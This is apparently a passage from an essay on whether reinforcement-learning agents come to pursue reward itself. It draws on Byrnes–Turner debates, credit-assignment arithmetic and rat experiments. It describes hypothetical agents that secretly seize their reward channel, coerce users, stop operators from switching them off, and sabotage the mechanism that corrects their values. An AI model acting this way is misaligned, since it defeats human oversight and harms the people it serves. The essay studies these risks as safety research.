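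His examples involve an agent that is supposed to make its user healthier. Its reward is a function of the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

| | Reward process is part of the world to optimize | Reward process is fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent plans ahead | It secretly prepares to take over its reward signal, then sets the signal as high as possible and defends it forever | It secretly prepares to force the user into endless exercise, and stops anyone from switching it off |
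| The agent doesn't plan ahead | It tampers a little by chance, earns reward for it, and tampers more and more | It games the measurements a little by chance, earns reward for it, and ends up threatening the user into exercising |

The standard objective belongs in the top left cell and current-reward-function optimization in the top right. The user is in serious trouble either way, because even an agent in the right-hand column values what the reward function measures rather than the reward signal, and heart rate and step count are poor measures of a good life.

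The difference between the rows affects how much warning the operators get, because only an agent that doesn't plan has to begin with small attempts that someone might notice.

Whether an agent understands how it gets its reward doesn't determine which column it belongs in. The rocks-and-diamonds agent that walks around the user knows that the user can change its reward function and plans accordingly, but it still scores every future by rocks and diamonds. An email agent that knows all about its graders could belong in either column.

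### What would prevent it

On this view, designers can rule out reward-seeking as an end by giving the planner a function of the state of the world and having it evaluate every future with the current version of that function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) notes that this is easiest when the agent knows its reward function. The agent in the grid knows its reward function, but the email agent doesn't, because its reward comes from a person reading an email.

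The nearest substitute would be a predictor of the graders' judgments. The developers could train it on past emails, freeze it, and give it only the email and the accounts in each imagined future as input. The plan to write a 1 into the memory cell would then gain nothing, because the cell isn't part of that input. Freezing the predictor would also prevent the agent from learning through a lucky accident that tampering is rewarded.

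But the frozen predictor would contain all the graders' mistakes, and a capable planner would search for emails that exploit them. If the graders never open the accounts, the predictor will learn to ignore the accounts too. The developers would have to retrain the predictor to fix this, and a planner that foresaw the retraining and judged it by the present predictor would have a reason to stop them. They could avoid that by building the planner to ignore future changes to its predictor, like the agent that walks straight across the user's square. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent has no motive to interfere when its designers write the planner this way. It is harder to say whether an agent that has learned a detailed model of itself would keep planning as if nobody could change it.

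## Which concepts get the credit when no cue precedes the reward

An agent's values come from credit assignment unless its designers specify them directly. When a reward arrives, many concepts are active in the agent's world model. Anyone who expects the agent to value correct bills, approval or reward is guessing which of those concepts will get the credit.

### Cookies and clouds

The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue imagines a machine that hands you a delicious cookie whenever something arbitrary happens, such as a cloud passing overhead. You would come to want the cookies without growing fond of clouds. If you could break into the machine and take the cookies with no other consequences, you would do so and forget about the clouds. The pessimist expects an AI agent to treat its reward button the same way.

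The optimist replies by imagining that someone has secretly put a radio-controlled device in your brain's reward system. This person watches you through a one-way mirror and presses a button to activate the device whenever you look at a wispy cloud. The optimist says you would come to like wispy clouds, at least until somebody told you about the device. The pessimist corrects this to liking to *look at* wispy clouds. He likes resting his head on a soft pillow, for example, but doesn't care about soft pillows that he can't rest his head on.

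They eventually agree on why the stories differ. The cookie is easy to notice, comes just before the reward and reliably predicts it, so it gets nearly all the credit. With the secret device, nothing comes between looking at the cloud and the reward, so looking at the cloud gets the credit.

The email agent is in a similar position to the cloud-watcher, but it has more in mind. When it presses "send", it may be thinking about the wording, the corrected entry in the accounts, the customer's relief and how a grader would judge its work. Pressing "send" won't keep much credit, because the agent also does it for bad emails, which earn nothing. The other concepts usually occur together, so it is much less obvious how they will share the credit.

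### Timing, order and simplicity

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes gives three considerations that bear on whether an agent will come to want the reward signal itself.

One factor is timing. If the learning rule mainly credits whatever comes slightly before a surprising reward, the reward signal arrives too late to get much credit. The pessimist in the dialogue makes a similar point about the feeling of pleasure, which comes after the brain's reward signal and so can't predict it. But the *thought* of a reward can come beforehand. An agent that thinks "this will score well" while writing has a concept of reward active early enough to get credit.

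The order of learning also matters, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers". A child learns that eating candy predicts a certain kind of reward. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict it equally well. By then the candy already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error to make the brain signals appealing, and she merely knows about them. Byrnes relates this to blocking, and to what statisticians call "explaining away", where finding one sufficient cause of an event makes other possible causes less likely.

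Finally, the learning rule may prefer to credit simple patterns in what the agent senses over abstract concepts. Byrnes was contrasting the amygdala, which he thinks makes predictions from fairly simple sensory patterns, with parts of the prefrontal cortex that can use abstract knowledge. He said he was still confused about how this works. This preference would make the email agent less likely to credit the reward signal, but also less likely to credit the task, because "the email reads like a polite confirmation" is a simpler pattern than "the accounts are now right".

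Byrnes expects any wireheading drive to be weak, meaning that the agent wants more reward, other things equal. An agent with a strong drive would want only reward. A weak drive could still be dangerous, but other desires could outweigh it.

### How concepts share the credit

We can check the claim about order using the weighted-sum value function from the discussion of Turner's view. When no further reward follows, the learning rule is

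wᵢ ← wᵢ + α ( r − Σ wⱼxⱼ ) xᵢ

The symbols mean the same as before, with r for the reward and α again at 0.5. The error in parentheses is the reward minus the sum of the predictions from all the active concepts. These concepts compete because they all learn from this one error.

Suppose "helpful email" already has a weight of 1 and fully predicts the reward. The agent then forms the concept "reward signal" and thinks about it during every good email. The prediction error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the weight of the new concept stays at 0 however many emails follow.

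If the agent forms the concept earlier, "helpful email" hasn't finished learning and there is still some credit to share.

| Rewarded emails before the agent starts thinking about the reward signal | Final weight of "helpful email" | Final weight of "reward signal" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |

An agent that starts with no knowledge of reinforcement learning will probably be near the bottom of the table. A language model pretrained on text about reinforcement learning could be at the top, which is why Turner gave up his argument that thoughts about reward would come too late.

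So far helpfulness has predicted reward perfectly. Now suppose that ten out of every 20 emails are helpful, and that the grader approves nine of these and one of the unhelpful ones. Approval matches helpfulness 90% of the time, and reward always follows approval. While the agent has no concept of approval, its weight for helpfulness averages about 0.9. Then it begins to think about whether the grader will approve. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume for now that it always guesses right. Here is what happens over four emails, two of which the grader gets wrong.

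| Email | Reward | Predicted reward | Error | Weight of helpfulness afterwards | Weight of approval afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful, rejected | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Helpful, approved | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.275 |
| Unhelpful, approved | 1 | 0.275 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.638 |
| Helpful, approved | 1 | 1.363 | −0.363 | 0.544 | 0.456 |

At the realistic rate of one mistake in ten emails, the shift takes longer. On average, the weights are 0.74 for helpfulness and 0.26 for approval after ten emails. Approval overtakes helpfulness after about 26 emails, and after 100 the weights are 0.08 and 0.92. In the long run, helpfulness loses all its weight, even though it was learned first, because each mistake produces a new prediction error until approval has all the weight.

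In ordinary experience, an imperfect predictor of reward can stay attractive when no better one is available. Byrnes still feels an urge to check his phone for likes, although there often aren't any. He can't tell beforehand which checks will turn up likes, so he has no better predictor than checking. The optimist in the dialogue uses this kind of example to argue that helpfulness will go on seeming good to the agent. The example supports him only if the agent can't tell in advance when approval and helpfulness will differ.

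With a hidden reward channel, the agent can only guess at the grader's decision. If it can't foresee any of the grader's mistakes, its guess about approval always matches its opinion of the email's helpfulness, and on average no weight moves from one to the other. But if it foresees half of the mistakes and otherwise assumes the grader will be right, the average weights eventually settle at about 0.97 for the guess and slightly below zero for helpfulness, because the guess includes all the information about reward that helpfulness does, plus the mistakes the agent foresees.

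More accurate grading slows the shift without stopping it. If the grader made one mistake in 100 and the agent could foresee every mistake, approval would overtake helpfulness after about 275 emails instead of 26, and a customer service agent might write 275 emails in a morning.

Approval and the reward signal are harder to separate. As long as nobody tampers with the scoring, the reward signal arrives exactly when the grader approves. If the agent thinks about both, the two concepts are active together at every email and receive identical updates, so the difference between their weights never changes. All three agents below predict every past reward perfectly.

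| Weight of approval | Weight of reward signal | Value of an approved email | Value of entering a 1 without approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an honest email has an 80% chance of approval, all three agents value it at 0.8, and only the last one would rather enter its own score. The developers can't tell which agent they have from more honestly scored emails. An ordinary fault could separate the two concepts, for example if approved scores always went missing on a certain server. But the agent would have to know about the fault when it sent the email, because none of the agents can predict a random fault.

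The optimist in the dialogue draws a similar distinction between two meanings of approval. An agent might care about what the current grading process would conclude, or about whatever that process outputs, even after the agent has interfered with it. Only the second gives the agent a reason to interfere, and the agent's past rewards are equally consistent with both.

### Blocking in rats

Animal experiments support the idea that cues share a single error. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) trained rats to go to a port for sugar water when they heard a sound. After 14 or 15 sessions, they added a flashing light to the sound for four days. Control rats also got sugar water with the light, but the sound that came with it was unfamiliar. A day after this pairing ended, both groups saw the light alone, without sugar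 water. The rats that had already learned to expect sugar water from the sound spent less time at the port during the light than the control rats did (p = 0.003).

The researchers then tested whether surprise was the missing factor. Many dopamine neurons fire when a reward is better than expected and don't respond when an animal fully expects it. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes recordings from monkeys in which 55–80% of dopamine neurons behaved roughly this way. Steinberg and colleagues used a laser to make the rats' dopamine neurons fire for a second as the expected sugar arrived. When these rats first saw the light alone, they responded to it more strongly than rats that had received the same stimulation between trials. Averaged over three presentations, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

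To check whether the stimulation had simply made the sugar more attractive, the researchers paired it with one of two flavors of sugar water. The rats didn't come to prefer that flavor. The researchers also point out that blocking couldn't happen if each cue had its own separate error, since training with the sound then wouldn't affect learning about the light. This is good evidence for the sum inside the learning rule. It doesn't show what the rats wanted, because they had reason to go to the port whether they wanted the port itself, the sugar or the brain's response to sugar.

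Blocking is also less dependable than the equations suggest. Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect*, reported 15 experiments that failed to find it in rodents. They accepted that the effect exists but thought researchers don't understand when it occurs. In a 2018 commentary, Soto argued that learning theory already explains the failures, because in ten of the experiments both cues came through the same sense. A reply, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, disputed this. If Soto is right, blocking works best between cues as different as a sound and a light. "The customer got help" and "the grader will think so" are much more alike, so a well-learned desire to help might block learning about the grader less than the calculation implies.

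### Rewards with no visible source

Something close to the secret remote control happened in a Montreal laboratory in 1953. James Olds had put an electrode in a rat's brain and let the rat wander around an enclosure about five feet square. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he delivered quarter-second bursts of current with a hand-held button. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a report from the University of Michigan, describes how the experimenter pressed the button each time the rat approached one corner, more or less expecting to deter it, but the rat kept going back. The experimenter could then draw the rat in any direction by stimulating it whenever it stepped that way.

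Like the cloud-watcher, the rat became attached to what it had been doing when the reward came. Its behavior changed completely when it could work the switch. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes rats that stepped on a pedal to stimulate themselves, some as often as 7,000 times an hour. One kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified floor to reach more stimulation, and they accepted more painful shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would accept for food.

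Olds also found that hungry rats would learn to run a maze to reach the pedal, so they weren't just stuck in a repetitive habit. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on day one and 12 seconds by day four, even though they hadn't yet had any stimulation that day to remind them of it. The effect was also common across the brain. Of 76 electrodes that Olds and his colleagues placed more or less at random, 47 affected the rats' motivation, and the rats sought out stimulation from 36 of those.

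These results are good evidence that an animal with control over a strong reward will pursue it even when doing so badly harms it, but weaker evidence that the rats wanted a bare reward signal. Like the cookie, the pedal was a visible object that came just before the reward. The current may also have caused a pleasant sensation, which could get the credit as the taste of a cookie does. Some human patients with similar electrodes reported extreme euphoria.

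Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, came closer to isolating the learning signal by stimulating only dopamine neurons in rats. They turned on a light and a tone for seven seconds, and a laser stimulated the neurons for the last five. They did this 25 times per session and gave the rats no food or drink. The rats soon began to move when the light came on, before the laser started. Those stimulated in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain, went right up to the light. Those stimulated in the neighboring substantia nigra moved vigorously, often in circles, but didn't approach it.

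Approaching the light did not bring on the stimulation, so a rat planning for reward would have had no reason to approach it. The light seems to have become attractive in itself. But in rats whose neurons the researchers were also recording, a single session of the cue without the laser returned the response to about its starting level.

Other rats received the light and the stimulation at unrelated times. They didn't develop a response to the light or start moving during the stimulation. For them, nothing consistently came before the reward, so there was nothing for it to strengthen. The email agent's reward, by contrast, consistently follows a certain kind of email. Hiding the reward channel removes the cue between the email and the reward, but the email still comes before the reward.

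*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* complicates this interpretation. In three experiments, artificial bursts of dopamine led rats to connect the preceding cues with whatever came after them, but did not make the cues themselves valuable. If this is how dopamine usually works, some of what looks like credit assignment in animals is an improvement in their world model. Byrnes's agent keeps these two kinds of learning separate, so the animal evidence may be a poor guide to exactly how it would assign credit.

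### A cue that changed from repulsive to attractive

Learned credit doesn't fully explain what animals want, either. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats to expect a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea in their mouths whenever a certain metal lever appeared. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the lever when it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

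The researchers then gave the rats injections that made their bodies crave salt, which had never happened to them before. The next day the lever appeared again, without the salt water. The rats approached it at once, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They had not yet tasted the salt water while craving salt, so they couldn't have learned that they would now like it. Their interest in a lever that predicted nothing didn't change. When their salt levels had recovered, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever.

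A value function that only stored past rewards would have kept the rats away until they had tried the salt again. Robinson and Berridge explain the result with an earlier model, set out in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which adjusts the learned value of a cue to the body's present state. In its simplest form,

present value = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned value of the cue and κ represents the body's state. In the state the rat was trained in, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose r is −1 and nothing else of value follows the cue. If the craving raises κ to about 7.4, log κ is 2 and the cue's value rises to +1.

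The rats can't have been pursuing a reward they remembered getting from the lever, because they had never had one. They don't seem to have been carrying out a plan to get salt either, since the salt had always arrived whatever they did. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier studies in which salt-deprived rats failed to choose actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it again. The instant change may therefore come from the brain's response to cues and tell us less about how a planner evaluates its plans.

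Byrnes explains such cases with two layers: learned predictors in the brain predict, for example, whether a plan will lead to eating salt, and older parts of the brain that monitor the body determine how good that would be at the moment. He likes this arrangement for AI because operators could immediately change what an agent wants, though he had no specific plan for doing it. It would also change the competition for credit. A predictor trained on the accounts to predict whether a bill was right wouldn't lose weight to approval, because it wouldn't be trained to predict approval.

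### What hiding the reward channel changes

For an agent with a single value function, hiding the reward channel makes the most difference when the grader's mistakes are hard to predict. Suppose the grader is wrong about one email in ten, at random, and the agent sees a button light up before each reward. The light predicts reward perfectly and helpfulness doesn't, so the value function eventually puts all its weight on the light. If the developers hide the button, helpfulness is the best predictor the agent has and keeps its weight of about 0.9, so the agent has a reason to help customers and sees no button to seize.

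That advantage disappears if the grader's mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, such as never opening the accounts. The agent's guess about the grader then serves as a cue, as the lit button did, and hiding the channel only makes the agent infer what it would otherwise have seen.

Hiding the channel also doesn't separate approval from the reward signal. An agent that comes to care about approval may value the grader's opinion, the number in memory, or some mixture of the two. The mixture depends on which concept the agent formed first and how often it thought about each, and developers can't determine either from its scores.

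Turner's plan was to make the agent care about the task before it thinks much about reward. If the developers could grade the early jobs perfectly, the agent's desire to help would get all the weight. Once the agent moved on to jobs with predictable grading mistakes, that desire would begin to lose weight, unless the agent stopped learning or found a way to protect it.

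## What the agent does once it learns how its reward is delivered

An agent can protect its desire to help customers only if it knows that something might change that desire. A capable agent will probably work out that someone is scoring its emails and that the scores are altering what it wants. It could then try to take over the reward channel or stop the channel from changing its desires.

### What an agent needs to protect its values

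The reader who discussed the hidden channel with Byrnes thought a standard model-based agent lacks both a model of its own values and a preference for keeping them, while Byrnes expected advanced agents to have both. The reader also thought people resist a reward button partly because they care about their identity, their self-esteem and the link between effort and reward.

The two may have had different agents in mind. MuZero predicts its own moves but doesn't represent how further training would change them, so the reader is right about planners like it. An agent that runs a company's accounts has to predict what it will do next month, and a good prediction would include the effects of its training.

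The preference for stability needn't be a separate component. As in the earlier goal-preservation argument, the agent only has to judge the future by its present values, provided those values concern the future. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes writes that drives of this kind aren't inevitable and come from preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months away.

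In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if he someday came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. An email agent could have either attitude to its work. The satisfaction that Byrnes compares to swallowing food when hungry sounds more like his taste in ice cream than his love for his children.

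The agent also has to think of the change when it chooses. Byrnes points out that learned desires are bound to be somewhat inconsistent, so the same plan can seem good or bad depending on how the agent thinks about it. "Enter a high score" might appeal to an agent that would reject "become an agent that ignores customers", even if the first leads to the second.

An agent that meets all these conditions might sabotage the channel rather than leave it alone. Byrnes expects an agent to sabotage the mechanism that edits its desires as soon as it can, unless it has come to like being edited. This could also block the operators' corrections, which go through the same mechanism.

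### Knowing about the channel without wanting it

In the optimist's second version of the cloud story in *Self-dialogue*, the person behind the one-way mirror comes out and tells you about the device in your brain. The optimist says you wouldn't immediately stop wanting to look at clouds, and might never stop, though he is less sure about that.

The update rule supports the first claim. Being told about the device changes your world model, but only reward changes your value function. If looking at clouds had a value of 0.875 before the conversation, it still does afterward. You go on liking clouds as long as the presses continue. If they stop, each unrewarded look halves the value, which falls to about 0.05 after four such looks.

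The pessimist answers with the example of a smoker who has never heard of e-cigarettes. A friend tells him that they satisfy in all the same ways as ordinary cigarettes but are cheaper and healthier. If the smoker believes this, he will want to try them even though he has never had one. The optimist objects that he would still feel an urge to smoke when he saw his usual brand, and that this urge matters.

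So the pessimist strengthens the story. The smoker is now completely certain that his friend is right, and the friend offers to replace his cigarettes with e-cigarettes forever. The pessimist thinks the smoker would accept despite any passing urge. The pessimist also thinks an agent that understood the reward button would likewise seize it, even if that meant losing the approval people had been giving it willingly.

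The story leaves out how much the smoker values having an actual cigarette. Suppose, using made-up weights, that he gives taste 3, calm 4, and health and cheapness 1 each. The e-cigarette then scores 9. The cigarette scores 7 plus whatever weight he gives to its being an actual cigarette, so he switches only if that weight is below 2. The pessimist had assumed it was zero. The optimist points out that, under the same assumption, an AI that wanted paperclips would give them up for reward, which neither of them believes.

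The comparison with the agent is also weaker than it looks, because an e-cigarette provides most of what the smoker already likes, whereas entering a score doesn't help a customer or correct a bill. A closer equivalent would be a device that has no taste, doesn't calm the smoker, and only affects the brain's reward system.

The pessimist then argues that you would be indifferent between a massage chair and a button that produces the same good feeling directly in your brain. The optimist replies that the feeling on your body comes just before the reward and has probably already received most of the credit for it, so the button offers something you have learned to want, not just reward. The pessimist concedes, and I think he is right to.

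The stories do show that a new belief can lead an agent to a better way of satisfying a desire it already has. So learning about the reward channel is dangerous for an agent that already gives reward some weight.

### How much desire for reward is too much

Byrnes thinks almost everyone has something like a weak drive to wirehead, but a strong drive, which means wanting only reward, is one that almost nobody has. Whether a weak drive is safe depends on what the agent could gain by acting on it.

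Let the agent score its plans by

value = w_T × (tasks done) + w_R × (reward received)

where w_T and w_R are the weights it gives to the task and to reward. Honest work yields 100 tasks and a reward of 100. Seizing the channel yields no tasks, because the agent foresees getting hooked, and a reward of 1,000.

- Honest work is worth 100w_T + 100w_R.
- Seizing the channel is worth 1,000w_R.

Seizing the reward channel is better for the agent when 900w_R exceeds 100w_T, that is, when w_R is more than one ninth of w_T. The agent would therefore seize the channel if it weighted the task eight times as heavily as reward, but not if it weighted the task ten times as heavily. If seizing the channel yielded a reward of 10,000, the threshold would fall to one ninety-ninth of w_T.

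We can apply this to the earlier example of blocking, in which an agent learned to value helpful emails before it started thinking about reward.

| Rewarded emails before the agent starts thinking about reward | Weight of the task relative to reward | Reward needed to tempt the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | More than 200 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | More than 400 |
| 3 | 15 to 1 | More than 1,600 |
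| 10 | 2,047 to 1 | More than 204,800 |

Learning about the task early helps a great deal. But even the case in the last row isn't safe, because an agent that controls the channel might be able to write a very large number, or keep writing a 1 for years.

This changes if the agent has diminishing returns to reward. Suppose it values a reward of r at 10√r instead of r. A reward of 100 is still worth 100, but 1,000 is worth only about 316, so the agent seizes the channel only if w_R is more than about 0.46 of w_T. If it could get 10,000, the threshold would fall back to one ninth. Without a ceiling on the value of reward, then, diminishing returns only increase the amount of reward needed to make seizing the channel worthwhile. If no amount of reward is worth more than 200, the agent never seizes the channel unless it cares more about reward than about the task.

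Diminishing returns also make an agent more cautious about gambles, even if it wants nothing but reward. If a failed attempt brings no reward, an agent that values reward in proportion to its amount will attempt the seizure when its chance of success is above 10%. The square-root agent needs a chance of about 32%, and the agent with the ceiling needs 50%. *Risk-Averse AIs*, a proposal from the research organization Forethought, argues that developers could often pay risk-averse AIs not to rebel. It expresses cautious optimism about training such AIs, because risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately. However, an agent that never sees its reward would need some other form of payment. TD learning also doesn't produce diminishing returns by itself, since it fits the value function to the plain sum of rewards.

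The arithmetic depends heavily on the assumption that seizing the channel ends the useful work. If the agent could enter its own scores and go on correcting bills, it would complete 100 tasks and get a reward of 1,000, so any positive weight on reward would be enough to make it seize the channel. An agent that puts little weight on reward is therefore deterred partly because it expects to get hooked on reward and stop correcting bills.

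Byrnes suggests that developers might find the concept of the reward signal in the world model and lock its desirability at neutral. This would set w_R to zero, so no amount of reward would tempt the agent. But they would also have to find every equivalent concept, such as "my score" and "the number in that memory cell".

### Refusing the first try

Deliberate incomplete exploration means avoiding an experience because it would change what one wants, as people avoid a nicotine habit by never smoking. An agent that cares about bills could similarly decide never to enter its own score.

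The first time matters so much because it abruptly changes the agent's estimate. Suppose an honest email is worth 0.8 to the agent, w_R is 0.05, and the agent could give itself a reward of 10. Before it has tried this, it values giving itself the reward at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it prefers honest work. If it tries once, the prediction error is 9.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of doing it again rises to 5.25.

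*AGI and Wireheading*, a post on the forum of the AI company Numenta, describes the same change in the basal ganglia, a part of the brain that helps select actions. Before the first try, the expectation of feeling good is indirect, and other concerns, such as neglecting one's family, can outweigh it. Afterwards, the basal ganglia have learned how rewarding the experience was and keep bringing it to mind.

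When the reward channel is hidden, merely watching it could be the experience to avoid. The optimist in *Self-dialogue* says you shouldn't want to see, in real time, a brain signal that comes half a second before each reward, because you would come to want that signal very badly. If the email agent found a live feed of its graders' decisions and wanted to protect its values, it would leave the feed closed, keeping the reward channel hidden from itself.

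Designers could also impose this kind of restraint from outside. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that leaves exploration to mentors and needs them less and less often. Its average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks towards zero. The agent's own plans never bring about any sufficiently simple condition that a program can check before a mentor has brought it about. The agent entering its own score might well be such a condition. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, this one doesn't need to care about the task or foresee what tampering would do to it.

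### Drift by small steps

Even if an agent refuses an obvious step like entering its own score, its values can change through steps it never planned. The pessimist illustrates this with an AI that enjoys watching movies of happy people because they happen to trigger its reward function. It starts making its own movies in iMovie. While playing with the settings, and without trying to fool its reward function, it finds that certain strange textures make a movie extremely pleasing to watch on a loop. The trouble gets worse when it notices that people might want to turn the movie off.

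The agent plans to do X, but because the world is complicated, it does something slightly different. If that earns more reward, its value function changes, so next time it aims for the new behavior and again deviates slightly.

Suppose we measure the emails' flattery in points, and each email turns out one point more or less flattering than the agent intended, with equal probability. If the graders always prefer the more flattering version, and the agent adopts as its new target any level of flattery that scored better than expected, its target rises by half a point per email on average. After 100 emails, it is aiming about 50 points higher, though no single email changed the target by more than a point.

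The optimist replies that a foresighted agent would recognize this danger and avoid it from the start. That seems possible for an agent that knows how it learns, but it would have to notice the trend across its emails and not just look at the latest one. It would also need a fixed record of how it used to write, because if it judged its emails only by its current taste, each month's flattery would look about right.

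Early learning is even harder to guard against. *Reward is not the optimization target* compares keeping the button away from a young agent to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib. *AGI and Wireheading* predicts that designers will soon find they can't give a "baby" AI easy access to its reward channel, because the AI will try it immediately and lose interest in everything else.

Hiding the channel helps with this, since a naive agent is less likely to stumble on a button it can't see. It doesn't fix the graders' mistakes, which shape the agent from its first email. By the end of *Self-dialogue*, the pessimist doubts that the agent ever has good values while also being competent and self-aware enough to protect them. If the pessimist is right, goal preservation starts late and protects the wrong values. I find this more worrying than goal preservation failing altogether, because the operators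 could still correct an agent that didn't resist.

### Would an exploring agent press a distant button?

A commenter on Turner's essay proposed a test. An agent moves around a grid and has a simple task near where it starts. Later, in another part of the grid, an automatic system sets a pattern of buttons, and the final pattern determines the reward. In 99% of rounds the pattern matches whether the agent did the task, and in 1% the reward is random. The agent can change the buttons, but the rule connecting patterns to rewards is fairly hard to learn.

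The commenter made a different prediction for each kind of agent:

- An agent trained by plain gradient descent would learn the task and never learn to use the buttons, as long as random presses usually had very bad results. If they were fairly harmless, a sizeable fraction of such agents would end up using the buttons instead of doing the task.
- A sizeable fraction of model-based agents like EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that needs less data, would learn to use the buttons even if mistakes were costly.
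- Agent57, which DeepMind designed to explore Atari games thoroughly, would be much better at working out the buttons and would collect the last 1%.

Turner said these sounded somewhat like predictions he would make, but he expected that an agent that hadn't tried the button early wouldn't want to rush over and press it later. The commenter answered that Agent57 would. He thought the changes that let an agent beat *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with rare, hard-to-reach points, are very similar to those that make an agent act as if reward motivated it. Turner hadn't looked at Agent57 specifically, but expected it not to optimize reward in the cases his essay covers.

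If the random reward is 1 or 0 with equal chances, an agent that only does the task earns 0.995 per round on average, and perfect control of the buttons would add 0.005. If a random pattern earns 1 half of the time, each experiment loses about 0.495, which would take 99 later rounds of perfect control to recover. The agent would probably need many experiments to learn the rule. An agent that already earns nearly everything therefore has little reason to explore, unless it plans for a very long future or its designers have given it an extra reward for novelty, as Agent57's did.

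Both men were making predictions rather than reporting results, but their exchange shows a conflict for designers. Deliberately incomplete exploration requires an agent to leave some things untried, while solving hard new problems requires a habit of trying things. The email agent is somewhat safer than the grid agent because its buttons aren't in view, but a strong explorer might look for them.

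### Does understanding move desire towards the wire?

Another reader raised a more general worry with Byrnes. A very simple agent that gets reward when someone presses a button will enjoy watching videos of the button being pressed. A slightly smarter agent will care about the real button, and one a little smarter still will realize that a wire runs from the button to its own reward circuit. The reader thought it would be very delicate to give an agent just enough intelligence to care about the button and not the wire.

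Byrnes answered that the agent abandons the video out of disappointment. When it watches the video and gets no reward, the video loses its appeal. He compared this to a woman who has always liked jazz but is now depressed. She puts some on, doesn't enjoy it, turns it off and probably doesn't try again.

The button doesn't disappoint the agent in this way, so nothing shifts its desire from the button to the wire. Byrnes imagines an agent that has a drawer full of similar buttons and wires them up for its own projects. It could understand the circuit perfectly and still think that opening the wall and shorting the wire is a terrible idea, because doing so would destroy what it likes best and leave it no longer caring about the loss.

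This is a good answer as long as the button always works. Suppose instead that the wire sometimes comes loose and the agent can see when it has. "The button is pressed and the wire is intact" now predicts reward better than "the button is pressed", so credit starts to shift toward the combination. A more intelligent agent will notice more of these discrepancies, and sooner. So the reader was right that intelligence can bring desire closer to the reward signal, but only when there is a discrepancy to notice. The email agent will probably meet far more discrepancies between helping and approval than between approval and the reward signal.

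### What people do

Both sides use people as evidence, because people learn from something like reward and can understand how it works. Byrnes doesn't want to take cocaine, and he concludes that reinforcement learning doesn't make an intelligent agent want it. The reader who worried about the wire drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, and thought that reinforcement learning within a lifetime can't fully explain what people want and that evolution must have made us care about the real world.

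Most of the evidence fits both readings.

| What people do | If people are after reward | If people are after particular things |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse a machine that simulates a perfect life | They add up the future rewards badly | They care about the family they would leave |
| Avoid addictive drugs | They expect illness, shame or prison to cost more reward later | They don't want their desires to change |
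| Become addicted after trying a drug | They have found a large reward | The first try changed their value function |
| Eat rich food when they aren't hungry | It is an easy source of reward | They like the food, which comes just before the reward |

A commenter argued that the last two rows count against Turner, because some people do travel abroad for drugs, and tasty food is legal, respectable and widely available. Turner accepted food as weak evidence for reward-seeking and raised his estimate slightly. He added that most people don't organize their lives around delicious food, which is what we'd expect if the drive is weak.

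To separate the two readings, we'd have to offer someone reward without side effects and without the thing that usually precedes it, before they had ever tried getting it that way. Byrnes imagines making such offers to a mathematician working on a famous problem. He thinks she would refuse a pill that gave her a false memory of finding the proof, and also one that gave her a cocaine-like high as pleasant as success. But he thinks she would take a pill that made her really experience figuring out something important and being admired for it. He also thinks at least some mathematicians would accept a proof handed to them in secret so that they could take the credit.

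If Byrnes is right, people don't pursue reward itself, but they aren't strongly attached to the task either. The mathematician would give up the theorem for understanding and admiration, which are closer to the reward. The email agent might similarly give up the bill for the grader's approval and still have no interest in the memory cell. But these are Byrnes's guesses about what people would choose, and real mathematicians might choose differently.

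Seth Herd argues that more capable agents pursue reward more accurately. As evidence, he mentions sophisticated hedonists with plenty of time and money who say they love new experiences, which he takes to mean that they have stopped caring about almost all the specifics. A commenter replied that many highly rational people give up reward when it conflicts with what they hold most dear. He argued that even if intelligence were slightly correlated with hedonism, that would not make reward the target, just as a correlation between intelligence and liking classical music would not make classical music the right taste.

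I agree with the commenter. People with unusual amounts of leisure are an odd sample, and loving new experiences could be another learned desire. Herd doesn't think wireheading will decide our fate. A machine that delivers bliss keeps running only if the agent builds it well, so the agent would have to plan a lot first, and its other motives would affect those plans.

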